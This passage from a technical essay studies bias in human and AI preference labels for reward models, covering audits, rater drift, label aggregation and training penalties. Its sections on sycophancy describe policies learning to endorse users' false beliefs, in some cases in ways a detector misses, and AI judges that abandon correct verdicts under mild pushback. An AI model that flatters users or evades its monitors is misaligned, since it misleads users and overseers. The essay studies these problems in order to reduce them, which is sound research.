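Developers write the guidelines, design the rating interface and decide what raters see, so they can run experiments to test for bias, which outsiders can't do with existing labels. Agreement between raters and reward model accuracy are common checks, but they are poor substitutes for these experiments.

### Why agreement and accuracy mislead

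Raters who share a bias can agree perfectly. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of classroom observers who all take "engagement" to mean raising a hand.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a shared cue can raise agreement. Crowd workers attached themes, such as distrust of vaccines, to 200 quotes from community conversations in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and each person worked under only one condition. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw themes that GPT-4 had proposed. Raters who worked unaided agreed unanimously on 8% of GPT-4's proposed themes, compared with 38% when those themes were highlighted in advance.

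The labels themselves also changed. Unaided raters found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four quotes, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. Raters who saw suggestions felt more confident and failed the check questions about as often as the others. The suggestions may have improved the labels, but the experiment had no independent standard to test this. Someone who looked only at agreement, confidence and check questions would have concluded that the labels had improved, though these measures could not establish it.

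Reward-model accuracy barely changes even when many labels are wrong, as Wu's reversals showed. It is even less useful for detecting a bias that raters share, because the test labels usually come from the same raters, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out. In the invented example, a reward model that ignored hedging would correctly predict 50% of the labels on otherwise equal pairs. One that had learned the raters' preference would predict 55%, so the bias would make it look more accurate.

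Wu found statistical tests that detect altered labels, in one case when only 10% of the labels were wrong. But these tests need several trained reward models or a set of labels known to be clean, and developers seldom have either. A randomised experiment can supply labels made without the cue.

### A randomised audit

Suppose a developer wants to know what the line praising uncertainty does to labels, and whether visible votes add to its effect.

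1. Have the base policy answer a random sample of prompts. Keep pairs in which one answer hedges and the other doesn't, and randomise which one appears on the left.
2. Write two versions of the guidelines that differ only in the line about uncertainty.
3. Assign each rater to one version at random. Raters shouldn't switch between versions, because they can't forget a line they have read.
4. Split each group at random again. Half of its raters see how five earlier raters voted on each pair, and the other half see no votes. The earlier raters worked alone, under the same version of the guidelines.
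5. Give all four groups pairs from the same pool, and record how often they choose the hedged answer.

If the answers in each pair are equally good and raters always follow the majority of the five votes, the results should look like this:

| Guidelines | Votes hidden | Votes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% |
| Praising uncertainty | 55% | 59% |

With votes hidden, the guideline that praises uncertainty adds five points. Showing the votes adds nothing under neutral guidelines but adds four points under the guideline that praises uncertainty. This four-point difference is the interaction, meaning that visible votes increase the guideline's effect from five points to nine.

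The raters copied every majority, but the 50% figure didn't change because the majorities favoured the hedged answer in only half of the pairs. To detect copying, the developer should compare how often labels match the earlier majority among raters who saw the votes and among those who didn't. In this example, labels would match 100% of the time in the neutral group that saw the votes and 50% of the time in the neutral group that didn't.

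The choice of votes shown to raters also affects what the interaction measures. If all raters saw votes from people with neutral guidelines, the interaction would measure only whether the line about uncertainty makes raters more inclined to copy. If each group saw votes made under its own guidelines, the interaction would also include the guidelines' effect on those votes, as it would in ordinary work. Live votes would be more realistic, but each rater would then influence the next, so the developer would need many separate groups, like the 60 in Becker and colleagues' experiment.

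Some pairs should go to several raters under the same conditions. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), people judged news articles under different definitions of bias. Most of the 7,200 article-definition combinations went to one person, but 15% went to two to four people. Agreement among people given the same definition was 0.56 for political bias and only 0.11 for gender bias, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because of this overlap, the researchers knew they could report that definitions shifted the average rating, but not that any one definition gave an article a stable label.

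### How many labels and raters

The number of independent labels needed in each arm of a two-way comparison is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares the developer wants to tell apart. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For shares of 50% and 55%, *n* is about 1,560.

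Labels from the same rater are not independent, so the developer needs more labels. The formula given earlier for correlated raters also applies to labels from one rater. If each rater gives 50 labels, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, times as many labels as if they were all independent.

| Labels per rater | Labels per arm | Raters per arm |
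|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,300 | 227 |
| 50 | 5,400 | 108 |
| 200 | 17,100 | 86 |

Having each rater label more pairs soon stops helping, and with fewer than about 78 raters in each arm, no number of labels is enough. A team of 40, roughly the size of OpenAI's for InstructGPT, could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

A small team can do better if everyone first labels a batch under neutral guidelines. Half of the raters then receive the new line, and the developer compares how much each half's labels change. This removes lasting differences in taste between raters from the comparison.

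Measuring interactions takes more labels. The four-point interaction above would take about 4,850 independent labels in each of the four groups, or about 335 raters per group at 50 labels each. All these figures assume that the correlation is 0.05. A pilot should estimate the actual correlation before the developer pays for the full audit.

### Four tests of what a label means

While this kind of audit compares groups, Ghafouri and colleagues propose diagnostics that mostly compare a single rater's responses with each other, to check whether a label reflects a preference at all.

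| Diagnostic | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | The same item, shown to the same rater in separate sessions | A bias that the rater has every time |
| Equivalent wordings | Items with the same meaning in different words | A cue present in both wordings |
| Order of presentation | The same two answers in both orders | Influences other than position |
| Shared meaning of criteria | Several items for each criterion, and information about the raters | A misreading that all groups share |

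When a rater chooses between two answers, the score on each of the first three tests is the share of repeated items on which the rater chooses the same answer. Numerical ratings count as the same if they differ by no more than a set amount, such as 15 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a score near 50% on the test over time as a sign that the rater probably had no real preference.

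Randomising the order of answers is enough to show whether raters favour one side on average. To score an individual rater's preference for one side, the developer has to show that person the same pair in both orders.

The fourth diagnostic is different because a rater can consistently apply the wrong interpretation of a term. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may still label the same response the same way every time. Researchers can look for items that divide groups of raters who otherwise judge alike, or interview raters about what they think the word means.

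When a rater scores the same answer inconsistently, it is hard to tell why. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. But they relied partly on content to decide, so they classed inconsistent scores for a greeting as no preference, and usually classed those for a contested question as a preference formed on the spot. They could not have distinguished the two from the scores alone.

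None of the three consistency tests detects an instruction that stays the same. Using them to filter labels can strengthen the instruction's effect. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs from the invented example twice, and the developer discards every label that changes. All ten choices decided by the guideline remain, along with 45 of the 90 random ones, which match by chance. The hedged answer's share rises from 55% to 59%.

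### A fixed set of pairs for measuring drift

Raters' accuracy can change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. Their accuracy averaged 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy rose and fell considerably. The researchers selected three of these workers to simulate drift, two of whom had passed the attention checks. Because the three were selected as clear cases, they don't show how common drift is.

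Changes in raters' standards are easier to see when they judge images, which have right answers, than when they judge preference pairs, which usually don't. In repeated training, the answers being compared also change from round to round. If raters choose hedged answers more often in round three than in round one, their standards may have changed, or the new policy may write better hedged answers.

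To separate these explanations, a developer can set aside several hundred pairs before the first round, keep them out of training and mix them unannounced into every later round. Both returning and new raters label them. Invented results for the share of hedged choices might look like this:

| Pairs and raters | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs, original raters | 55% | 60% |
| Fixed pairs, raters who joined in round 3 | – | 55% |
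| Newly written pairs, original raters | 55% | 63% |

The original raters' share of hedged choices rose by five percentage points on answers that had not changed, so the raters themselves had changed. The newcomers judged as the original raters did at the start, so a change in the guidelines or the screen is an unlikely cause. The original raters had probably got used to hedging. A revised guideline would have been a more likely explanation if the newcomers had also chosen hedged answers 60% of the time. On newly written pairs, the original raters' share rose by eight points, so roughly three of those points come from the answers themselves.

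The developer should compare returning raters' new labels with their own earlier ones, because people who stay in the job may differ from those who leave. New raters should come from the same source as the original ones, because raters from another source may also differ.

Examiners have long used a similar method. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes trend scoring, in which markers rescore answers from an earlier test to show whether marking has become stricter or more lenient. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) examines how the choice of answers to rescore affects the resulting statistics. A developer can also avoid a misleading result by choosing the fixed set at random. If the set contained only pairs where the first raters had unanimously chosen the hedged answer, the share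 choosing it would fall on relabelling even if raters' preferences had not changed, because some of that unanimity was luck.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) shows why totals are not enough to detect drift. Its 25 raters labelled techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in 150 dialogues, once before and once after about two weeks of similar work. The number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, and agreement between raters rose only from 0.319 to 0.327. Yet on average raters kept only 65% of their original labels for each technique. They marked "labeling" 46% more often and "liking" 25% less often.

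Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the raters had become more skilled, partly because AI models did slightly better when trained on the later labels. But the test labels for those models came from the same raters, so the later training labels may just have been closer to the raters' current habits. No new raters labelled the dialogues in the second round, and all the original raters had attended a question-and-answer session after the first round. The study therefore can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the session.

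Giving raters some items twice without telling them takes less work, but a small number of these hidden repeats can miss drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, partly for whether the writing was annoying, and each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One switched seven labels to or from "annoying", three in one direction and four in the other. The second switched two, both to "annoying". McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would allow, found no drift in either person. But the second person's rate of "annoying" labels among papers from 2026 had risen from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, and two changed labels were far too few to confirm or rule out a shift of that size.

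A statistical model can combine the evidence from all rounds. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* estimates how severe each examiner is in each period. Adapted to preference pairs, such a model could say

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=d_j+b_{r,t}$$

where *P* is the chance that rater *r* chooses the hedged answer in pair *j* at time *t*. The term *d* describes the pair, and *b* is the rater's tilt towards hedging at that time. If every pair were new in each round, adding 0.2 to all the tilts in a round and subtracting 0.2 from all its pairs would fit the labels equally well. A drift that all raters shared would then look like a change in the answers. The fixed pairs remove this ambiguity because their *d* stays the same. Returning raters can't serve as the fixed point, since raters' standards often change between tests, as *Accuracy of performance-test linking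 based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes.

### An audit of raters' own state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk designed an audit for drift in raters under sustained distress. Their hypothesis, still unconfirmed, is that these raters come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and postpone practical advice.

The more direct part of the audit needs a developer's records. Developers rarely record how raters feel, so the audit uses substitutes, such as the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work, the length of the session and the gaps between labels. The hypothesis gains support if preferences shift with these measures after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes, and loses support if they stay stable. Even a clear pattern would not establish the cause, because raters who see more distressing prompts may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

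Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest experiments that compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions. These would need ethical review. If a team has to label distressing material anyway, a gentler option is to randomly assign each rater to judge the fixed pairs before or after that work.

Outsiders can run the other part of the audit on finished models. It uses 200 prompts, with 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. One of the measures is

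$$\frac{V+1}{R+1}$$

where *V* is the number of sentences in an answer that affirm the user's feelings and *R* is the number that turn to advice or outside help. The hypothesis predicts high values for prompts about distress and ordinary values for neutral ones. The audit compares this with a model that training has made equally warm on every topic.

That rival explanation is weak because raters who are not distressed would also want a grieving user to get more comfort than someone who asks for a fact, and a developer may want the same. The planned pilot study would not settle the matter either. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model whose preference data included judgements by GPT-4o, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it would test only whether their measures work.

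### From a measured tilt to a change in the policy

If a guideline adds the same amount Δ (delta) to the score of every hedged answer, the formulas given earlier predict its effect on an ideally optimised policy:

$$\frac{\text{odds of hedging after training on labels with the cue}}{\text{odds of hedging after training on neutral labels}}=e^{\beta\Delta}$$

In the randomised audit, Δ is the difference in log-odds between the two groups who saw no votes, which is ln(55/45) − ln(50/50) = 0.20. With 1,560 independent labels per arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.34. Suppose β is 5 and a policy trained on neutral labels would hedge in 30% of its answers.

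| | Δ | Answers that hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.06 | 37% |
| Best estimate | 0.20 | 54% |
| High end of the interval | 0.34 | 70% |

An audit large enough to detect the guideline's effect can therefore still leave its consequences very uncertain. To forecast them usefully, the developer would need many more labels and a realistic value for β.

The calculation of Δ is also too simple if answers differ in quality. Suppose that raters with neutral guidelines choose the hedged answer 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 10% of the time in the other half. A Δ of 0.20 raises the overall share only from 50% to 51.8%. Calculating Δ from that share gives 0.07, about a third of the true value. The model with a separate term for each pair avoids this error if each pair has several labels. The effect is also easier to detect in pairs whose answers are similar in quality.

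This forecast compares two trained policies, so it doesn't by itself predict amplification. Amplification depends on the hedged answer's total advantage over the unhedged answer under the guideline, including any difference in quality. A guideline can have a large effect even when training makes hedging rarer than in the base policy, as in the earlier example where hedged answers were less clear.

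The developer can test the effect directly, without guessing β. They train one reward model on the labels from each arm, use each model to pick the best of *N* answers from the same base policy, and count how many of the chosen answers hedge. Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test, but without labels from randomly assigned raters. Random variation in training can also make two reward models differ, so the developer should train several on each arm's labels and check that hedging rates differ more between arms than within each arm.

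## What reduces the bias, and what the tests of each remedy show

Once an audit shows that a cue biases the labels, the simplest remedy is to remove the cue and repeat the audit. Developers who can't remove it have to correct for the bias later, when they combine the labels or train on them.

### Better instructions

A pretest is a small audit that the developer runs before the main labelling begins. It can catch unexpected effects, as when a reworded question in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game moved raters towards the wrong rule. But with 20 raters in each group, 50 labels per rater and the correlation assumed earlier, a pretest can reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. It would usually miss the five-point effect in the invented example.

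Explicit criteria help when raters would otherwise fill a gap in the instructions in the same way, as some of OpenAI's raters may have done when they favoured answers with a US hotline number. Chiang and Lee's most precise instruction also made raters agree more, though only on film reviews. But splitting a vague word like "quality" into accuracy, clarity and tone doesn't guarantee three separate measurements. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) describes how a high rating on one criterion can raise a worker's ratings on the others, and how a bad overall impression can lower all of them. Giving each criterion to different raters would prevent some of this but would cost more. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test the idea.

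Developers often have no reason to prefer one layout or wording to another. They can then rotate several defensible versions, assigning each rater to one at random, so that no single version biases the whole dataset. If three versions lead raters to choose the hedged answer in 55%, 48% and 50% of otherwise equal pairs, the pooled share is 51%, and the hedged answer's lead falls from 0.20 points under the first version to 0.04.

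Real differences between versions can be large enough for this to matter. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the five tweet layouts described earlier. The share of tweets that people marked as hate speech had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across layouts. If those layouts are typical of what a developer might choose, the result from a single layout will usually differ from the long-run average by about 2.7 points, and an average over five layouts by about 1.2.

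Rotating the guidelines can't remove a bias that all the versions share. The reward model also doesn't see which version a rater used, so it may learn a compromise that no group of raters chose. The developer should therefore record the version behind each label. Rotation suits only features that the developer has no preference about. If raters are supposed to reward admissions of uncertainty, a version that discourages them weakens that instruction. The case for rotation rests mostly on arithmetic, since no experiment seems to have trained a reward model on rotated guidelines.

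### A checklist and its one case study

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts 12 questions from a checklist for business decisions. One question is whether the task gives workers any idea of how other people judged an item. Another is whether an early item could become a reference point for later ones. A developer can go through the list in an afternoon, before paying for any labels.

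The researchers tried the checklist on their own task, in which workers rated web pages from "strongly opposing" to "strongly supporting" on questions such as whether zoos should exist. Using the checklist, they came to suspect three biases, and a pilot with 109 workers supported two of them. Workers' average ratings correlated with their own opinions (0.27), and their first ratings correlated with the average of their remaining ratings (0.31). Agreement between workers, corrected for chance, was only 0.21.

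They then redesigned the task. In the new version, with 56 workers, both correlations were close to zero and agreement was 0.79. But they had made several changes at once, removing pages without a clear viewpoint, requiring workers with better records, recruiting from more countries and going from two topics to nine. Removing the unclear pages would have raised the agreement score even if workers had judged no better. The score compares disagreement about the same page with disagreement between pages, and pages that take clear sides differ more. The smaller group of workers also made any remaining correlation harder to detect.

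This remedy would have a greater drawback for chatbot developers. Their equivalent step is to drop pairs of answers that are close in quality, and Wu's label reversals suggest that reward models learn much of their finer judgement from those pairs.

Draws and colleagues also applied the checklist to 27 published crowdsourcing studies. They judged that eye-catching but irrelevant features could have influenced workers in 93% of them, and that other people's opinions could have done so in 15%. Only eight of the papers discussed any such bias. A checklist could draw attention to risks that researchers overlook, but the case study didn't measure how much it improves labels.

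### Sealed answers first, discussion afterwards

A developer can stop raters from copying one another by collecting each person's label before showing them anyone else's. Workers in Eickhoff's experiments were four to ten points more accurate when they couldn't see earlier votes. This method protects only the first label, though. Many of Teplitskiy and colleagues' reviewers changed scores they had already recorded after seeing other reviewers' scores, so the developer has to keep the first label even if raters may revise it later.

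The same precaution may work for advice from AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people are less likely to rely on such advice uncritically if they must make their own decision before seeing it.

Keeping raters from conferring also has a drawback, because they can't correct each other's mistakes. If four of five raters miss a wrong dose in a medical answer and the fifth spots it, a sealed vote favors the dangerous answer four to one, but a short discussion would probably reverse the result. Raters can also read a criterion such as "helpful" differently without knowing it, and collecting more sealed labels will record the disagreement without resolving it.

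There is little direct evidence that discussion improves labels. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, group members saw one another's votes but not their reasons. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports that collaboration helped annotators understand one another's perspectives and showed the researchers how differently annotators interpreted the labels. This is useful for rewriting guidelines, even if the labels don't improve. The ICML trial provides little evidence on discussion because all its reviewers could read each other's reviews.

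A developer can get much of the benefit of both methods with a procedure like this:

1. Each rater labels the pair alone and writes a one-line reason.
2. The developer stores these labels permanently.
3. Raters who disagree read each other's reasons and discuss the pair, without seeing a count of votes.
4. They may submit a second label, which the developer stores separately.
5. If the discussion shows that a criterion is unclear, the developer changes the written guidelines for everyone on the same date.

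The last step deals with informal influence among raters, the kind that worries developers most. A chat room remark such as "careful answers hedge" can spread from rater to rater without leaving a record. Once the developer writes it into the guidelines, an audit can measure its effect like that of any other instruction.

If raters are meant to report facts, the second label is probably better to train on whenever somebody has pointed out an error. If they are meant to represent public taste, the first label is safer, because discussion may persuade them to give up preferences that the developer wanted to record. The procedure also needs several raters per pair. Having three people label 5% of the pairs would add 10% to the number of labels, before any discussion.

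### Why weighting raters by agreement can reward conformity

Raters who never see each other's labels can still respond to the same cue, so their labels may share a bias. Developers with several labels per pair might try to correct this by giving more weight to reliable raters. The classic method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which sought to estimate observers' error rates in patient records when the true answers were unknown.

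The method starts with a guess at the true label of every item, usually the majority vote. It treats these guesses as correct and calculates how often each rater errs. It then recalculates the probable true labels, giving more weight to raters who seem to err less, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. When there are two possible labels and each rater is equally likely to mislabel either kind of item, a rater with accuracy *a* gets the weight ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). That is 1.39 for a rater who is right 80% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time.

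The method's key assumption is that raters err independently (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). If they do, agreement is good evidence of reliability, because they seldom make many of the same mistakes. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) notes that quality-control methods generally treat workers who often agree with the majority as more reliable. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) more bluntly calls the Dawid-Skene approach "a popularity contest for labels".

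Suppose three of five raters always choose the longer answer, which is the better one in 60% of pairs. The other two judge independently on merit, and each is right 80% of the time.

| Raters | True accuracy | Accuracy the method estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Three who choose the longer answer | 60% | 100% |
| Two who judge on merit | 80% | 56% |

The three form a majority on every pair, so the method starts by treating the longer answer as correct and never stops doing so. Its final labels are right 60% of the time, no better than a simple majority vote. A method that counted the three votes as one and used the true accuracies would be right 83% of the time. A developer who used the estimated accuracies to decide which raters to keep would dismiss the two best.

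More raters do not necessarily solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which every judge is right more often than not. For one kind of true label, however, the judges tend to vote the same way, sometimes for the wrong answer. A method that assumes the judges are independent gives this agreement too much weight, and adding more judges does not eliminate the resulting errors. The best possible rule also uses the strength of the agreement as evidence about the true label, and its error rate approaches zero as judges are added. The model is an extreme case, but a method that allowed for correlation also outperformed the classical ones on three real tasks with six AI judges.

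### When another check adds nothing

A developer might instead send each doubtful label to one reviewer after another. Suppose that a label has a 50% chance of being correct, and that independent reviewers approve a correct label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. After five approvals, Bayes' rule gives a 99.9% chance that the label is correct. But if there is a 20% chance that the reviewers share a bias that makes them all approve this label whether it is right or wrong, the chance that it is correct after five approvals is only 70%. After 20 approvals it falls to 51%, because such a long unanimous run would be very unlikely without the shared bias.

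Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method assuming independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label in this way. Their method tracks both explanations, that the label is right and that a bias supports it. It then chooses whether to accept the label, ask for another check, get a fresh label, refer the case to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved.

The method's gains in tests were modest. When shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking the two explanations together reduced the expected loss, which combines errors and costs, by 4.65% on average compared with tracking them separately. Planning several steps ahead reduced it by 10.05% compared with planning one. In a test on a fact-checking dataset, the method made no errors and cost 2.67% less than separate tracking and 16.99% less than one-step planning. Its choices are optimal only if the developer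 knows how likely and how strong each bias is, which is hard to learn without trusted labels. It also assumes that each item has a correct label, so it doesn't suit questions of taste.

### Removing raters who disagree

Dropping unreliable raters can add a bias of its own. Suppose 55 of 100 raters always prefer hedged answers and 45 always prefer plain ones. If the developer drops 20 of the 45 for disagreeing with the majority, the share who prefer hedged answers rises from 55% to 69%, and the lead of hedged answers in the reward model grows from 0.20 to 0.79 points. Agreement among the raters also rises, so the change may seem to have worked. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, warns that pursuing high agreement scores in this way creates a manufactured consensus and silences minority views.

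Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing raters for inconsistency, which seems fairer than removing them for disagreement, also changed majority verdicts on harm. A developer can reduce this risk by removing raters only for failures unrelated to opinion, such as missed attention checks, and by comparing the labels with and without those raters.

Another option is to keep everyone's labels and train a model to predict each rater's labels separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models were still more accurate for raters who agreed more with others. Having more labels from a person made no statistically significant difference. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that keeping minority labels in the data doesn't by itself ensure that a model represents them well.

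### A penalty during training

If some bias remains in the labels, a developer can still counteract it during training. Shapira and colleagues propose an agreement penalty, which subtracts an amount λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief.

The right size of the penalty follows from the earlier result that training multiplies the odds of a trait by *m*₁/*m*₀. Here *m*₁ is the average weight, *e*^(β*r*), of the base policy's answers that agree with the user, and *m*₀ is that of its corrections. Subtracting λ from the score of every agreeing answer multiplies *m*₁ by *e*^(−βλ), so training now multiplies the odds of agreement by

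$$e^{-\beta\lambda}\,\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The odds stay where they were if this equals one, and solving for λ gives (1/β) ln(*m*₁/*m*₀). If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, training doesn't increase agreement and the penalty should be zero. The full formula is therefore

$$\lambda^*=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If agreement adds 0.20 points to any answer's score and quality varies in the same way in both groups, λ* is 0.20 at every β. Otherwise, λ* depends on β. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while half of the agreeing answers score 0 and half score 1. Both groups average 0.5, but λ* is 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 10, because stronger optimisation shifts more weight to the agreeing answers that score 1.

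Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, the penalised policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would have produced. This is because the penalty subtracts the same amount from all agreeing answers, which doesn't change the relative probabilities among the agreeing answers or among the corrections. It changes only the split between the two groups, returning it exactly to the base policy's level.

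The base policy's level may be too high. If the base policy endorses 30% of false beliefs, so will the penalised one. The formula also sets no penalty when a bias only slows an improvement. In the earlier example where hedged answers were less clear, λ* is zero, although the guideline had a large effect. For a trait like hedging, which developers may want more of on some questions, returning to the base policy's level could undo an improvement.

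Computing a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not work on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps average agreement at the base policy's level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

### The detector, and a test of a similar penalty

To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Endorsement is hard to detect because an answer can imply that a belief is true or leave out the facts against it. Suppose that a detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers and makes no other mistakes. With a base rate of 30%, a lead of 0.20 points and β = 10, a penalty that should hold agreement at 30% lets it rise to 41%. The answers that the detector misses rise from 3% to 19% of all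 answers, so training has taught the policy to agree in ways that the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they point to an experiment with a similar one. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) built their detector from the reward model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an answer. They used about 400 examples to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate sycophantic answers from others. The probe classified 94% of held-out answers correctly in one reward model, the only one for which they report this figure.

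They subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They set the multiple so that, across different answers to the same prompt, the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward. They chose it by rule of thumb, to keep the original reward dominant, so it lacks the guarantee that comes with λ*.

For the test, a chatbot commented on 300 poems. Each request said that the user liked or disliked the poem, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the stated opinion had made the comments more positive. As the researchers increased the number of best-of-N candidates, up to 32, the comments depended more on the user's opinion with the original reward and less with the penalised reward.

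So a penalty can reverse the direction of the effect, at least for this form of sycophancy. But the test was fairly easy, because some of the probe's training examples were also comments on poems that the user liked or disliked, though on different poems. The researchers did not measure whether the comments became less useful in other ways, and left that for later work. They also used only best-of-N, and training a policy against the probe would give the policy more opportunity to exploit the probe's mistakes.

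With a second reward model, best-of-N surprisingly reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further. This reward model had learned only from AI-generated preferences, so it may have avoided a bias that human raters would have introduced. Papadatos and Freedman also suggest that it may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy.

### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

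Instructions influence AI judges as well as human raters, though AI judges don't get tired or talk to colleagues. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, seven AI models labelled the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' study under 12 task designs, three times each. The designs differed in whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

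Median agreement was 0.91 (Fleiss' kappa for three runs) when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 (Cohen's kappa for two designs) when the design changed. Because these are different statistics, the drop of 0.15 is only a rough guide to the effect of changing the design. The 0.76 also compares each design's most common label over three runs, which removes some random variation and should have made the figure higher. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

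People were less sensitive to the design than the AI models were. Across designs that didn't ask for confidence, the share of tweets that the AI models called hate speech had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with 2.7 for people across their five layouts. This comparison is loose too, because the human and AI designs differed. There is clearer evidence that people and models can react in opposite ways. Judging both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. A developer therefore can't test guidelines on people and assume that the results hold for an AI judge.

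Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 AI judges the same question in positive and negative form, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. The most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, contradicted itself in 5.7% of cases, and the smallest Llama model did so in 66%. The Llama models leaned towards "yes" and the GPT models towards "no". Such a lean would push every label in the same direction, so averaging wouldn't remove it. Larger models were generally more consistent, and newer ones may do better still. The questions were also about single texts, and a habit of saying yes has less effect when a judge compares two answers.

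Wu tested whether 15 AI judges, after choosing between chatbot answers, would accept a false statement about which one they had chosen. When Wu made the statement calmly, nine judges accepted it in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some of the nine seem to have relied on their own written reasons to reject it. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 1.5% of trials when its reasons were still in view, but in 51.7% when it had given a choice without reasons.

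In another condition, Wu stated the judge's choice correctly but pushed mildly against it. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median judge gave up its choice in 91.4% of trials. This doesn't affect a developer who asks for only one verdict, but it matters when judges debate one another or answer follow-up questions, because a judge that yields so easily may adopt whatever the last speaker said.

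### Panels of AI judges

Several AI judges are not necessarily much better than one. Three leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.56 in Hossain and colleagues' tests, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing different companies made little difference. Mixing strong models with weaker open-weight ones (models that anyone can download) made the errors much less correlated:

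| Panel | Equivalent independent judges, general pairs | Majority correct, general pairs | Majority correct, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Three leading models, different companies | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On the general pairs, the three leading models were so accurate that using more varied judges did not improve the results. On the safety pairs, where no panel did very well, the mixed panel did best, but the differences were small and there were only 300 pairs.

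Correlated errors can also make a comparison between two chatbots look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, counting every vote as independent evidence produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair once. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the judges' shared mistakes and to choose a voting method. Their selection tool chose a plain majority vote on all eight factual datasets they applied it to.

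### When AI judges help

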